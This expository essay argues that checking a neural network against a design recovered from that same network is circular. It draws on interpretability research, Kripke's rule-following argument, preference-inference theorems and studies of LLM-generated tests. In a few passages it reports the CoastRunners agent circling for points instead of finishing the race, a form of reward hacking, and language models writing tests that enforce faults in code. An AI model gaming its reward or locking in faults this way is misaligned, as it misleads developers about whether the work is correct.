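A network can have several different faithful descriptions. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts compute *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁ again, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ again, and *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. The network combines all six results with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is *x*₂.

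An analyst could describe this network by its first part alone, which computes *x*₂. Another could combine a part that computes *x*₁ with one that computes *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, since *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) is also *x*₂. The second circuit needs both of its parts, and both circuits match the network on all four inputs. If the engineers had wanted the network to return *x*₁, the network would be wrong on two of the four inputs, but both circuits would still match it.

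Researchers have disagreed about how networks learn to combine rearrangements. The network is given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each rearrangement by a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case in which the "matrix" is a single number. They argued that the network instead relies on classes of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move the third object to first place, and that the patterns that had looked like matrices were a by-product of these classes.

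Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, revisited the same task and found a structure that both accounts had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices from the first account rearrange. For five objects, the set can consist of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. One mechanism therefore includes both the matrices and the rearrangement of a fixed set of things. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the case to argue for better auditing of interpretability research, because both earlier studies had passed peer review and looked credible but turned out to be only partly right.

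Wu and colleagues also had a stricter way to compare explanations. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of it, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken it. With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every pair of rearrangements, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

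This result is about correctness as well as faithfulness, because accuracy here means agreement with the true combination of two rearrangements, which is defined mathematically without reference to any network. Wu and colleagues used the recovered mechanism to shorten a proof and took their standard of correctness from that definition, so their check isn't circular.

Having two teams recover a design from the same model does not remove the circularity. If both teams study the alarm and write "75 or above", their agreement is good evidence that the model's threshold is 75, but not that it should be 75, since both teams got the number from the same faulty model.

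### What complete recovery would change

Interpretability researchers are still some way from recovering the complete design of a large model, and several have turned to nearer-term goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

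Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses examined have one main function and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. If this holds up, researchers may be able to study a network's own neurons without first training a stand-in for the network, though knowing what most neurons respond to would not tell them how the neurons work together.

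Even if the optimists are right and analysts eventually produce a perfect recovered design, with no gap at any layer and no missing feature, the comparison will be no better a test of whether the model is sound. A match would show only that the document is accurate, because each improvement in faithfulness brings the document closer to the model, defects included. In the alarm example, the draft that gave the threshold as "70 or above" was the least faithful of the three descriptions and the only one that differed from the model where the model was wrong. A perfect design of the pedestrian detector would record its reliance on legs in full detail, but a reader would still need to know about pedestrians to recognize that reliance as a defect.

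A newer technique shows the same limit especially clearly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn internal activity into text and another copy to turn the text back into activity. The training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activity. It doesn't directly reward faithful text, though the text became more informative during training in the paper's evaluations. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the text had kept the information in the activity. If the model had mistaken a pathogen for a harmless yeast, text that preserved the mistake would still earn the full reward.

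### Why new data do not help

The circularity resembles the familiar statistical mistake of using the same data to find a hypothesis and to test it. Suppose the analysts look only at readings from 0 to 49, see that the alarm stays silent, and write "the alarm never sounds". This will be right every time if they test it on the same 50 readings, but they will find 25 mismatches if they test it on readings from 50 to 99, because the model sounds the alarm from 75 upwards.

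Testing on new data guards against descriptions that fit only the cases their authors examined. Palumbo and colleagues built a separate set of formulas for analysing their model and split it into training and test portions. Lan and colleagues recommend that auditors test an explanation on kinds of data that were not used to produce it.

New inputs don't remove the circularity when the description is true of the model on every input. The rule "75 or above", for example, matched the alarm on all 100 possible readings. The pedestrian team in the opening example used thousands of new images, but the result was still circular because the team judged each of the network's responses by a document that came from the network.

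The engineers can also reuse data without circularity. If they compare the alarm with the intended rule on the same readings they used for training, their success rate may overstate how well the alarm works on other readings. But if the training readings include 72, they will find that the alarm stays silent when it should sound, and that failure is real even though they have used the reading before.

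## Whether intent can be inferred from the mechanism

Someone could object that the analysts of the temperature alarm stopped too early when they recorded the threshold of 75 as a plain fact about the model. People can often tell what an unfamiliar device is for by taking it apart, and may then see that it is faulty. A mechanic who finds a snapped belt in a strange engine recognizes it as a fault, not part of the design. If a deep enough analysis could reveal a network's purpose in the same way, engineers could recover the intended design from the network and check the network against it.

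But the mechanic already knows a good deal about engines and why people build them. The objection succeeds only if analysts can infer the purpose from the mechanism without such knowledge.

### What makes a failure a malfunction

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that a machine's physical workings do not even determine which function it computes. He was attacking functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the states of a program that many kinds of hardware could run. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript.

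A machine that people use for multiplication, like any real machine, sometimes goes wrong and eventually wears out, so its outputs never match multiplication for all pairs of numbers. They may match another function, "nultiplication", just as well. Nultiplication gives the product of two numbers when both are below some enormous *N*, and zero otherwise. If *N* is larger than any number anyone will ever enter, the two functions agree on every pair people try.

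A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and no physical measurement shows what that is. An examiner can establish only that the machine is malfunctioning "if considered as an implementation of" some particular program. We therefore can't show that a machine multiplies by saying it would give the true product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle, since we have to set the machine's breakdowns aside to find out which function it computes, but we can't recognize a breakdown without already knowing the function. The alarm's silence at 72 degrees is a malfunction if its program is "70 or above" and correct operation if it is "75 or above".

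People rarely notice this, according to Burgess, because somebody designed the machines they deal with and can say what those machines were meant to compute. A trained network is an intermediate case. Its developers can say what they wanted it to do, but they did not design its internal parts, so they cannot say what a given neuron is supposed to do. The word "function" hides this difficulty because it can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. When interpretability researchers say that a feature's function is to detect legs, they have usually established only that it detects legs.

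The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) covers the better-known form of Kripke's argument, about people. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in the person's past answers rules this out, so the sceptic asks what fact about the person rules it out.

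One reply is that people mean whichever function they are disposed to compute, but dispositions include bad habits. Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, then Smith means a function other than addition and has answered correctly. The philosopher Jared Warren tries to repair the account by counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when a person is sober and rested. This excludes slips due to tiredness, but Smith forgets to carry in normal conditions too. Warren's critics add that no description of normal conditions could exclude every rival function unless it specified that the person means addition. Engineers could likewise discount the alarm's behaviour on a failing battery, but it is also silent at 72 in normal conditions.

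David Lewis proposed that some functions are more natural than others. Quaddition has an arbitrary break at 57, which makes it "worse by a disjunction" in his words, so the person means addition. James Shaw drops the metaphysics and proposes that people mean the most regular continuation of their clearly good answers. Either principle would count against a rule that sounds an alarm from 75 upwards but skips 88, but would not favour a threshold of 70 over one of 75, because those two rules are equally regular.

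Other philosophers defend the idea that a physical system can compute a definite function. In *Kripke on Functionalism and Automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that the standard account of computing a function escapes Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) answers Hilary Putnam's related argument that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states. Chalmers argues that Putnam's proof fails and gives a more careful account of what implementation requires.

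If these replies succeed, analysts can say which function the alarm computes. But that function is "75 or above", and the alarm computes it perfectly. The circularity argument therefore doesn't depend on Kripke's scepticism, only on the weaker claim that establishing what a machine computes doesn't establish what people wanted it to compute. Letting users stipulate the function would settle what was wanted, but Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, asks which user would have the right to do so, and leaves the question open.

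### Any intention fits any behaviour

A theorem about inferring people's wishes makes the weaker claim exact. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and tries to work out what that person wants. People make systematic mistakes, so the program has to separate their wants from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone does not allow this. They use four terms:

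- A policy *π* gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases.
- A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if *p*(*R*) = *π*, which means that together they produce exactly the observed behaviour.

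The theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = *π*. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always returns *π*. Any wish is therefore compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person fails to act on the wish.

The same reasoning applies to the alarm if the intended threshold takes the place of the reward function, and the development process takes the place of the planner:

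| Threshold the developers intended | Effect of development | Threshold of the finished alarm | Proper repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | None | 75 | None |
| 70 | Raised it by 5 | 75 | Lower it by 5 |
| 80 | Lowered it by 5 | 75 | Raise it by 5 |

An alarm that correctly sounds at 75 degrees and a faulty one that sounds at 75 but was meant to sound at 70 behave identically at all 100 readings, so more observation cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. A wrong guess about the intended threshold can also make the alarm worse. If the developers had intended 80, an engineer who tried to repair the alarm by lowering its threshold to 70 would make it wrong at ten readings instead of five.

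Scientists often deal with a surplus of hypotheses by choosing the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three compatible pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be, but that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

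- The indifferent planner, which always returns *π*, goes with a reward of zero for everything. The person wants nothing and merely acts.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, goes with a reward of 1 for whatever *π* does and 0 for anything else. The person wanted to do exactly what they did, every time.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, goes with the negative of that reward function. The person always did what they least wanted.

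These pairs are simple because a short program can construct them from the policy, and any compatible pair already contains the information needed to produce the policy. The third pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward, which works on every pair. The planner −*p* does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*, and the description of the pair is almost the same length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

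For the alarm, the greedy pair corresponds to the first row of the table, in which the developers wanted 75 and got it. Any system, however bad, can be explained in the same way, as doing what its developers wanted. This is usually the simplest explanation because it doesn't have to include how anything went wrong, but an analyst who always preferred it would never find a defect.

The second half of the paper is less secure than the first. To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable account of a person to be more complex than the degenerate ones, and they conjecture that it is. They argue that human biases take a lot of information to describe. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than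 for wine. But a long account can still be the shortest one that generates such complicated behaviour.

The conjecture may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave nothing for the laws to explain, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. This objection does not affect the basic theorem or the reversal of sign, which are enough to prevent an analyst from inferring an intention from behaviour.

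Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They call such premises "normative assumptions", and people use them constantly. If analysts found an alarm with a threshold of 74.6, they would guess that somebody had wanted 75, because they know from experience with people, not from the alarm, that people like round numbers. The same assumption would mislead them in the example, where the threshold is 75 and so already looks intended.

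### What the internals add

The observer in this theorem sees only behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers can inspect every weight. The proof still works if *M* stands for the complete mechanism instead of the policy, because we can conceive of a development process that would produce *M* whatever the developers intended. But that process may be very unlikely, and details of the mechanism might make some intentions far more plausible than others.

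Suppose the analysts look again and find that the model subtracts 5 from the reading and compares the result with 70. The model behaves as before, but the number 70 now appears inside it, and the subtraction looks like a mistake. But the sensor may read 5 degrees too high, in which case the subtraction corrects the reading and the alarm is right. The analysts can find out by checking the sensor against an accurate thermometer, but not by studying the weights.

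An unused branch is a similar clue. The model might contain a second path that would sound the alarm from 70 upwards if a stronger signal did not suppress it. If a programmer had written such a path by hand, they might have wanted the alarm at 70 and blocked it by accident, or they might equally have abandoned the idea and forgotten to delete the path. Training can leave behind a path that nobody wanted. Inconsistent parts are also ambiguous. If a warning lamp lights at 70 and the siren sounds at 75, one of the thresholds could be wrong, or the device could have two stages of warning.

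An engineer can use each clue to decide where to look and what to ask the developers. This is especially valuable in a large model, where nobody would otherwise know which of a billion weights to ask about. But the analysts still have to choose between explanations that fit the mechanism equally well.

A perfect model would not remove the choice. In an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help to find a person's preferences. Byrnes guessed that it would not help without another function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. The wiring diagram does not include those labels. In the alarm, the subtraction could be labelled "calibration" or "error" without changing the arithmetic.

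Analysts also cannot rely on abstraction to filter out the mistakes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as an abstraction that may leave out detail but must respond to interventions as the circuit does. Under this definition every circuit is an interpretation of itself, although not a useful one, so a valid interpretation can include the circuit's defects.

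Causal abstraction is a common way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. They then take part of the activity from one input, put it into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, this test can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

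They also tried it on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A random model cannot do this, but a sufficiently flexible translation made it agree with the algorithm on 100 per cent of the interventions. Allowing only linear translations prevents such matches, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly. A match through a simple translation is still some evidence of real structure, since the translations could be simpler as training went on. But analysts who expect to find a hidden 70 in the alarm should be wary if they find it through a complicated translation.

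Defining understanding as the ability to repair does not avoid these questions, because the desired behaviour has to be specified first. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose roughly this definition for neuroscience. They require someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit to be able to find the smallest set of changes that would give it a desired behaviour, without searching by brute force. In their example of the brain's reward network, the desired behaviour might be any in which an addictive stimulus no longer produces a reward, a goal that comes from medicine. Analysts who understand the alarm in this sense know how to change 75 to either 70 or 80.

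The most promising internal clue would be a represented goal. Some AI systems plan, and a system that plans may well represent the outcome it is planning for. Researchers who found that representation would learn the model's own purpose, but developers often fail to give a model the goal they had in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent never finished the course, because it could get a high score by crashing round in circles. If it represented a goal, that goal was more likely a high score than a finished race, and anyone who took it for the developers' intention would wrongly conclude that the agent was doing what they wanted. Audits for hidden objectives depend on this difference, since they look for goals that the developers did not choose.

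A language model might also represent its developers' intentions separately, as it represents other facts about people. Those representations would come closer to supporting the objection, but they could be wrong, so engineers would have to check them against what the developers had decided.

### Exceptions to a system's own rule

Software engineers have a method for finding errors without knowing in advance what the code should do. Dawson Engler and colleagues introduced it in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) and used it to find hundreds of errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. They inferred programmers' beliefs from the code. For example, if a program reads data through a pointer, which holds the data's address, the programmer presumably believed the pointer was valid. If the same routine has just established that the pointer is empty, the two beliefs contradict each other,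 so at least one must be wrong.

Other beliefs are only probable. Programmers may always release a lock after taking it because the rule requires it, or the two calls may appear together by coincidence. If the code releases the lock in 999 places out of 1,000, the rule is probably real and the exception is probably an error. Engler and colleagues ranked such cases by a standard statistic,

*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

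where *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply, *e* is the number that follow it, and *p*₀ is the proportion expected by chance. With *p*₀ set at 0.9, the lock scores about 10.4, and a programmer would look at it early.

The method assumes that the people who wrote the code knew the rule and usually followed it. This is reasonable for an operating system in daily use, where errors in most of the locks would soon halt the machine. The inference fails when the error is the regular pattern. If programmers had omitted a necessary check in 999 places and included it in one, the method would flag the one correct place as the error. Likewise, if Smith carried once by chance and answered 38 to 19 + 19, the method would flag that correct answer.

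Correct rules can also have rare exceptions. Of the 74 years divisible by four from 1804 to 2096, all are leap years except 1900. A calendar program that handles 1900 correctly follows the four-year pattern in 73 of 74 cases, which scores about 2.5. An alarm that sounds at every reading from 75 to 99 except 88 follows its pattern in 24 of 25 cases, which scores only 1. The method would rank the correct treatment of 1900 as more suspicious than a real fault in the alarm. It also would not flag Lotus 1-2-3, which followed the four-year pattern without exception and so wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year.

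It is also unclear whose beliefs a neural network's regularities express. A programmer may have had a reason for each of the 999 releases of a lock, whereas a network's regularities come from training. They may still be useful, since a network that treats one image differently from almost all similar ones deserves a closer look. But the pedestrian detector's reliance on legs is itself a regularity, so an analyst looking for exceptions might flag the one wheelchair user it detected by luck and overlook all those it missed.

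### Selection as a source of purpose

Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, although nobody designed them. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan explains such statements by history. Roughly, a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why they were reproduced. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. On this account, a mechanism can fall short of a standard even if nobody designed it. Burgess rejects the idea and holds that if the heart is merely a product of evolution, Darwinians can say what it does but not what it is for.

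Training gives a network's features a history similar to that of evolved traits. It adjusts one network rather than breeding many, but it repeatedly changes the weights in directions that improve the score, so a feature usually exists because it or its precursors helped to do so. The objective and the training labels play the role of natural selection, except that people chose them for a reason.

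This approach can work in the alarm example. Suppose the training data contained only three readings from 70 to 74, all labeled "sound the alarm". Three readings were too few to lower the threshold, but they show what training rewarded. By that standard, the model's failure to sound the alarm at 72 is an error, and engineers can identify it without asking anyone what the alarm was for.

However, they learn this from the labels, not the model. Two teams could train alarms and end up with identical weights and a threshold of 75, even though the first team labelled readings of 70 and above as alarms and the second team labelled readings of 75 and above. On the historical account, the first alarm is defective and the second is not, yet analysts would recover the same design from both. If function depends on history, analysts cannot determine it from the weights alone.

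The history may also be too coarse to show what a mechanism is for. Philosophers have long debated this question using frogs, which snap at flies and at other small dark moving things. Nearly all such things were edible in the ponds where frogs evolved, so it is unclear whether selection made the frog's eye a detector of flies, of food, or of small dark moving things. On the last description, a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made no mistake. The same problem arises for the pedestrian detector if every person in its training images was on foot. A feature for pairs of legs and a feature for pedestrians would have received the same score, so the training record cannot be used to tell which one the feature is.

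Finally, the account treats whatever training rewarded as the standard, and that may not be what anyone wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea of explaining apparently irrational human behaviour as rational in the environments where people evolved. They object that this assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". For an AI model, the corresponding assumption is that the training objective matches the developers' intention. The CoastRunners agent did what its objective rewarded, so its circling would count as proper functioning. So would a network's failure to detect wheelchair users, if the people who labelled the street images had marked only walkers as pedestrians.

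## What happens when tests are derived from the code they test

So far the case for circularity has rested on arguments and small examples. In ordinary software, researchers can measure its effect by taking programs with known faults, generating tests from the faulty code, and counting how many of the faults the tests catch.

A test runs a program on an input and checks the output. The test oracle is whatever decides which output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run it on 1900 and see that it returns "false", but to judge that answer, a tester has to know from another source that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has a list of right answers, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem, and one easy way around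 it is to take the answers from the program itself.

### Recording the present output

EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests for Java programs. EvoSuite searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible, and Randoop generates inputs at random, guided by earlier runs. Both tools then run the program and record its output as the expected result. The recorded output serves as a regression oracle, which treats the program's current behaviour as correct and flags later changes. The tools can also detect crashes and breaches of some general rules, but Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* that they miss failures that depend on what the program is meant to do.

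Suppose a programmer had written the temperature alarm by hand, with the same wrong threshold:

```
def alarm(reading):
    threshold = 75
    return reading >= threshold
```

A generator that tries a reading of 72 gets `False` and writes the test `assert alarm(72) == False`, which passes. When someone later corrects the threshold to 70, the test fails. A developer who trusts the tests may conclude that the correction broke something and undo it. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warns that such tests hinder repairs for this reason.

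Language models can make the same mistake just by reading the code. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot a function called `find_sum` that returned *a* + *b* + 1. Copilot wrote tests that pass only if the function returns 4 for 1 and 2, and 1 for 0 and 0.

### Language models that have read the faulty code

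In an early experiment, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*) examined whether language models judge a test by what the code does or by what it should do. They gave four models, all since superseded, code and tests from 24 Java projects and asked whether the expected result in each test was correct. The models saw either the correct code or a version with an injected fault. Given the surrounding code and documentation as well, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60 per cent of the correct results with correct code but only 47 per cent with faulty code. DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55 to 39 per cent. The models were poor judges even with correct code, but the drop shows that their judgements partly followed the code as written.

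More recent models have the same weakness when they write the tests themselves. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on Python exercises from three standard collections. The models wrote ten solutions to each exercise. The researchers kept at most one wrong solution per exercise and left out any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find. They then asked the models for tests, and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

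Tests written from the exercise description alone detected about 25 per cent of the faults. When the faulty program appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work, the tests detected about 14 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average, and this drop was not statistically significant for any model.

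Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests did not make up for the loss caused by showing them the code, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and instructions to check its work, compared with 4,374 from the descriptions alone, but still caught fewer faults. In one of the collections, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the full descriptions together with the code.

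The study also separates the choice of inputs from the choice of expected outputs. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, but it detects the fault only if its expected output is also right. Tests written from descriptions alone had the highest detection rates, yet often the lowest triggering rates. Models that had seen the code therefore chose inputs that triggered the faults but, it seems, wrote the wrong expected outputs. The researchers did not check the expected outputs directly, but neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they covered explains the difference.

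A detection rate of 25 per cent is still low, partly because hard faults were selected. Another reason is probably that hiding the code removes one source of shared error but not all of them. A model that misread a description when it wrote the program can misread it again when it writes the tests. This kind of shared error kept the chance of a defect high in the earlier probability calculation.

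Tests written from faulty code can still catch some of its faults. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, tested 11 older models on three collections of exercises. On the first, tests written from faulty code alone caught 53 per cent of the code's faults, compared with 81 per cent for tests written from the description. The figures were 39 and 67 per cent on the second collection, and 34 and 59 per cent on the third. A tool that only recorded the program's output would have caught none. These rates are higher than those in the 2026 study, probably because Huang and colleagues did not leave out the easy faults.

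The two studies disagree about how much a description helps a model that also sees faulty code. On the first collection, Huang and colleagues found that adding the description raised detection from 53 to 75 per cent, whereas the later study found almost no benefit. Huang and colleagues also tried 41 tasks from real Python projects, where the models detected 13.5 per cent of faults after seeing the corrected code and 7.1 per cent after seeing the faulty code. The models had produced any correct tests for only these 41 tasks out of nearly a thousand, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

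### Tools that keep only passing tests

Many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. This rule removes the language model's mistakes, but also every test that reveals a fault. Mathews and Nagappan measured the effect on 287 faulty programs written by students in an introductory course. CoverAgent, a tool with this rule, discarded 470 tests that failed on a faulty program and passed on the correct solution. For 171 of the 287 programs, the tests it kept passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. Copilot doesn't filter its tests. They exposed the fault in 194 programs, and in 12 they passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one.

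Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined what happens to such tests as a project develops. They took 145 changes that developers had made to three widely used Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and made 60,780 small artificial alterations to the changed code. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a language model could catch when it saw both the original and the altered code. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, without the correct version, and allowed it up to six rounds to write a test that passed. They ran each of the resulting 16,416 tests on both the faulty and the correct code.

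| Kind of test | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In one case from SciPy, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test required that error. The fault-revealing tests appear in the table only because the researchers kept tests that were still failing after the last round, whereas an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

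Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the libraries, for a median of four to nine months depending on the library. At the end, between 83 and 91 per cent still enforced their faults. Most of the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the code, which removed the faults without anyone detecting them. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36 per cent of the faults in SciPy, but only 6 per cent in Qiskit and 8 per cent in pandas.

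The faults were artificial, and the study used one fairly small model. A stronger model might detect more faults. But if a tool keeps only the tests that pass on the faulty code, none of those tests can reveal the fault, however good the model is.

### Tests written from requirements

The alternative is to derive tests from what people want the program to do, without using the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) tried this with ten real bugs from a Java library of text and number utilities. Five language models received a requirement in plain language and the outline of the function, but not its code, and wrote an oracle. The researchers wrote a reference oracle for the same requirement and compared the models' oracles with both the reference and the program.

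Four of the five models agreed more often with the requirement than with the program. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, agreed with the requirement in 89 per cent of cases and with the program in 86 per cent. The fifth, Gemma-3n, agreed with each in about 71 per cent of cases. All the models did poorly on a bug that involved counting decimal digits.

Ma and Eistv call their study a pilot, and it is weak evidence about independence. The differences are only two or three points, partly because the reference oracle and the program already agreed in 96 per cent of cases. They did not test the same models with the code in view, so the study can't show how much the models gained from not seeing it. They also wrote the requirements by hand after comparing the buggy code with its corrected version, so the requirements were independent of the bug but not of the corrected program. In ordinary use nobody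 has the corrected version yet, and the requirements have to come from the people who want the software.

### When outside knowledge is independent

A language model that catches a fault in the code it is reading must be using information beyond the code's logic. Some of that information is in the names developers choose. A name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` records what a developer intended, and it can be right even if the code is wrong. In the 2024 experiment on Java projects, replacing the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var1` lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5 to 47.1 per cent. The rest of the information comes from training. The model was trained on many calendars and sorting functions and learned what they usually do.

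Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by what a tester could cite to defend a verdict, such as a written specification, another implementation or the language model's own knowledge. They separate the model's knowledge from a specification because nobody can inspect it. They also rank other implementations by independence. A separately developed program is a better reference than several programs written by one language model, which may all contain the same mistake.

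The same test applies to a test writer's knowledge, and the answer depends on the fault. Suppose a calendar program treats 1900 as a leap year. Someone who learned the rule about centuries from an astronomy book can catch the error, but someone who learned the calendar from Excel can't. Comparing Excel with Lotus 1-2-3 wouldn't help, because both share the error. In the alarm's case, even excellent general knowledge is of little use, because nothing about alarms makes 70 right and 75 wrong. The engineers chose 70, so a test writer has to learn it from them or from something they wrote.

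The test writer must also rely on knowledge of what the code should do over the code itself. Copilot can add 1 and 2, and the name `find_sum` showed the function's purpose, but Copilot still wrote tests that matched what the code did. The experiments may also overstate how much useful knowledge a model brings. Molinelli and colleagues warn that the public collections researchers use are likely to be in the models' training data, so a model may have memorized the right solution to a well-known exercise. It would not have memorized a company's private software.

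These experiments concern ordinary programs, and the percentages do not carry over to neural networks. If anything, a design recovered from a network is likely to be a worse reference. The tests that language models wrote in the experiments were mostly meant to check what a program should do, so they could disagree with the program. Analysts who recover a design remove any disagreement between their description and the network. A perfectly faithful description would therefore never disagree with the network, just as EvoSuite's recorded outputs never disagree with the code that produced them.

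### What regression oracles can detect

Suppose a programmer tidies up the alarm code and accidentally types `>` instead of `>=`. The alarm now stays silent at exactly 75. A recorded test that expects it to sound at 75 fails, which exposes the mistake without anyone needing to know the right threshold. Regression oracles are meant to catch this kind of change. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) similarly says that recorded tests detect later changes in behaviour but not faults already present when the tests were recorded. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend tests generated from code for protecting mature software, and warn that in new software such tests are likely to "bake in" errors.

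If *M*₀ is the version that supplied the recorded outputs and *M*₁ is the current one, the tests check whether

*M*₁(*x*) = *M*₀(*x*)

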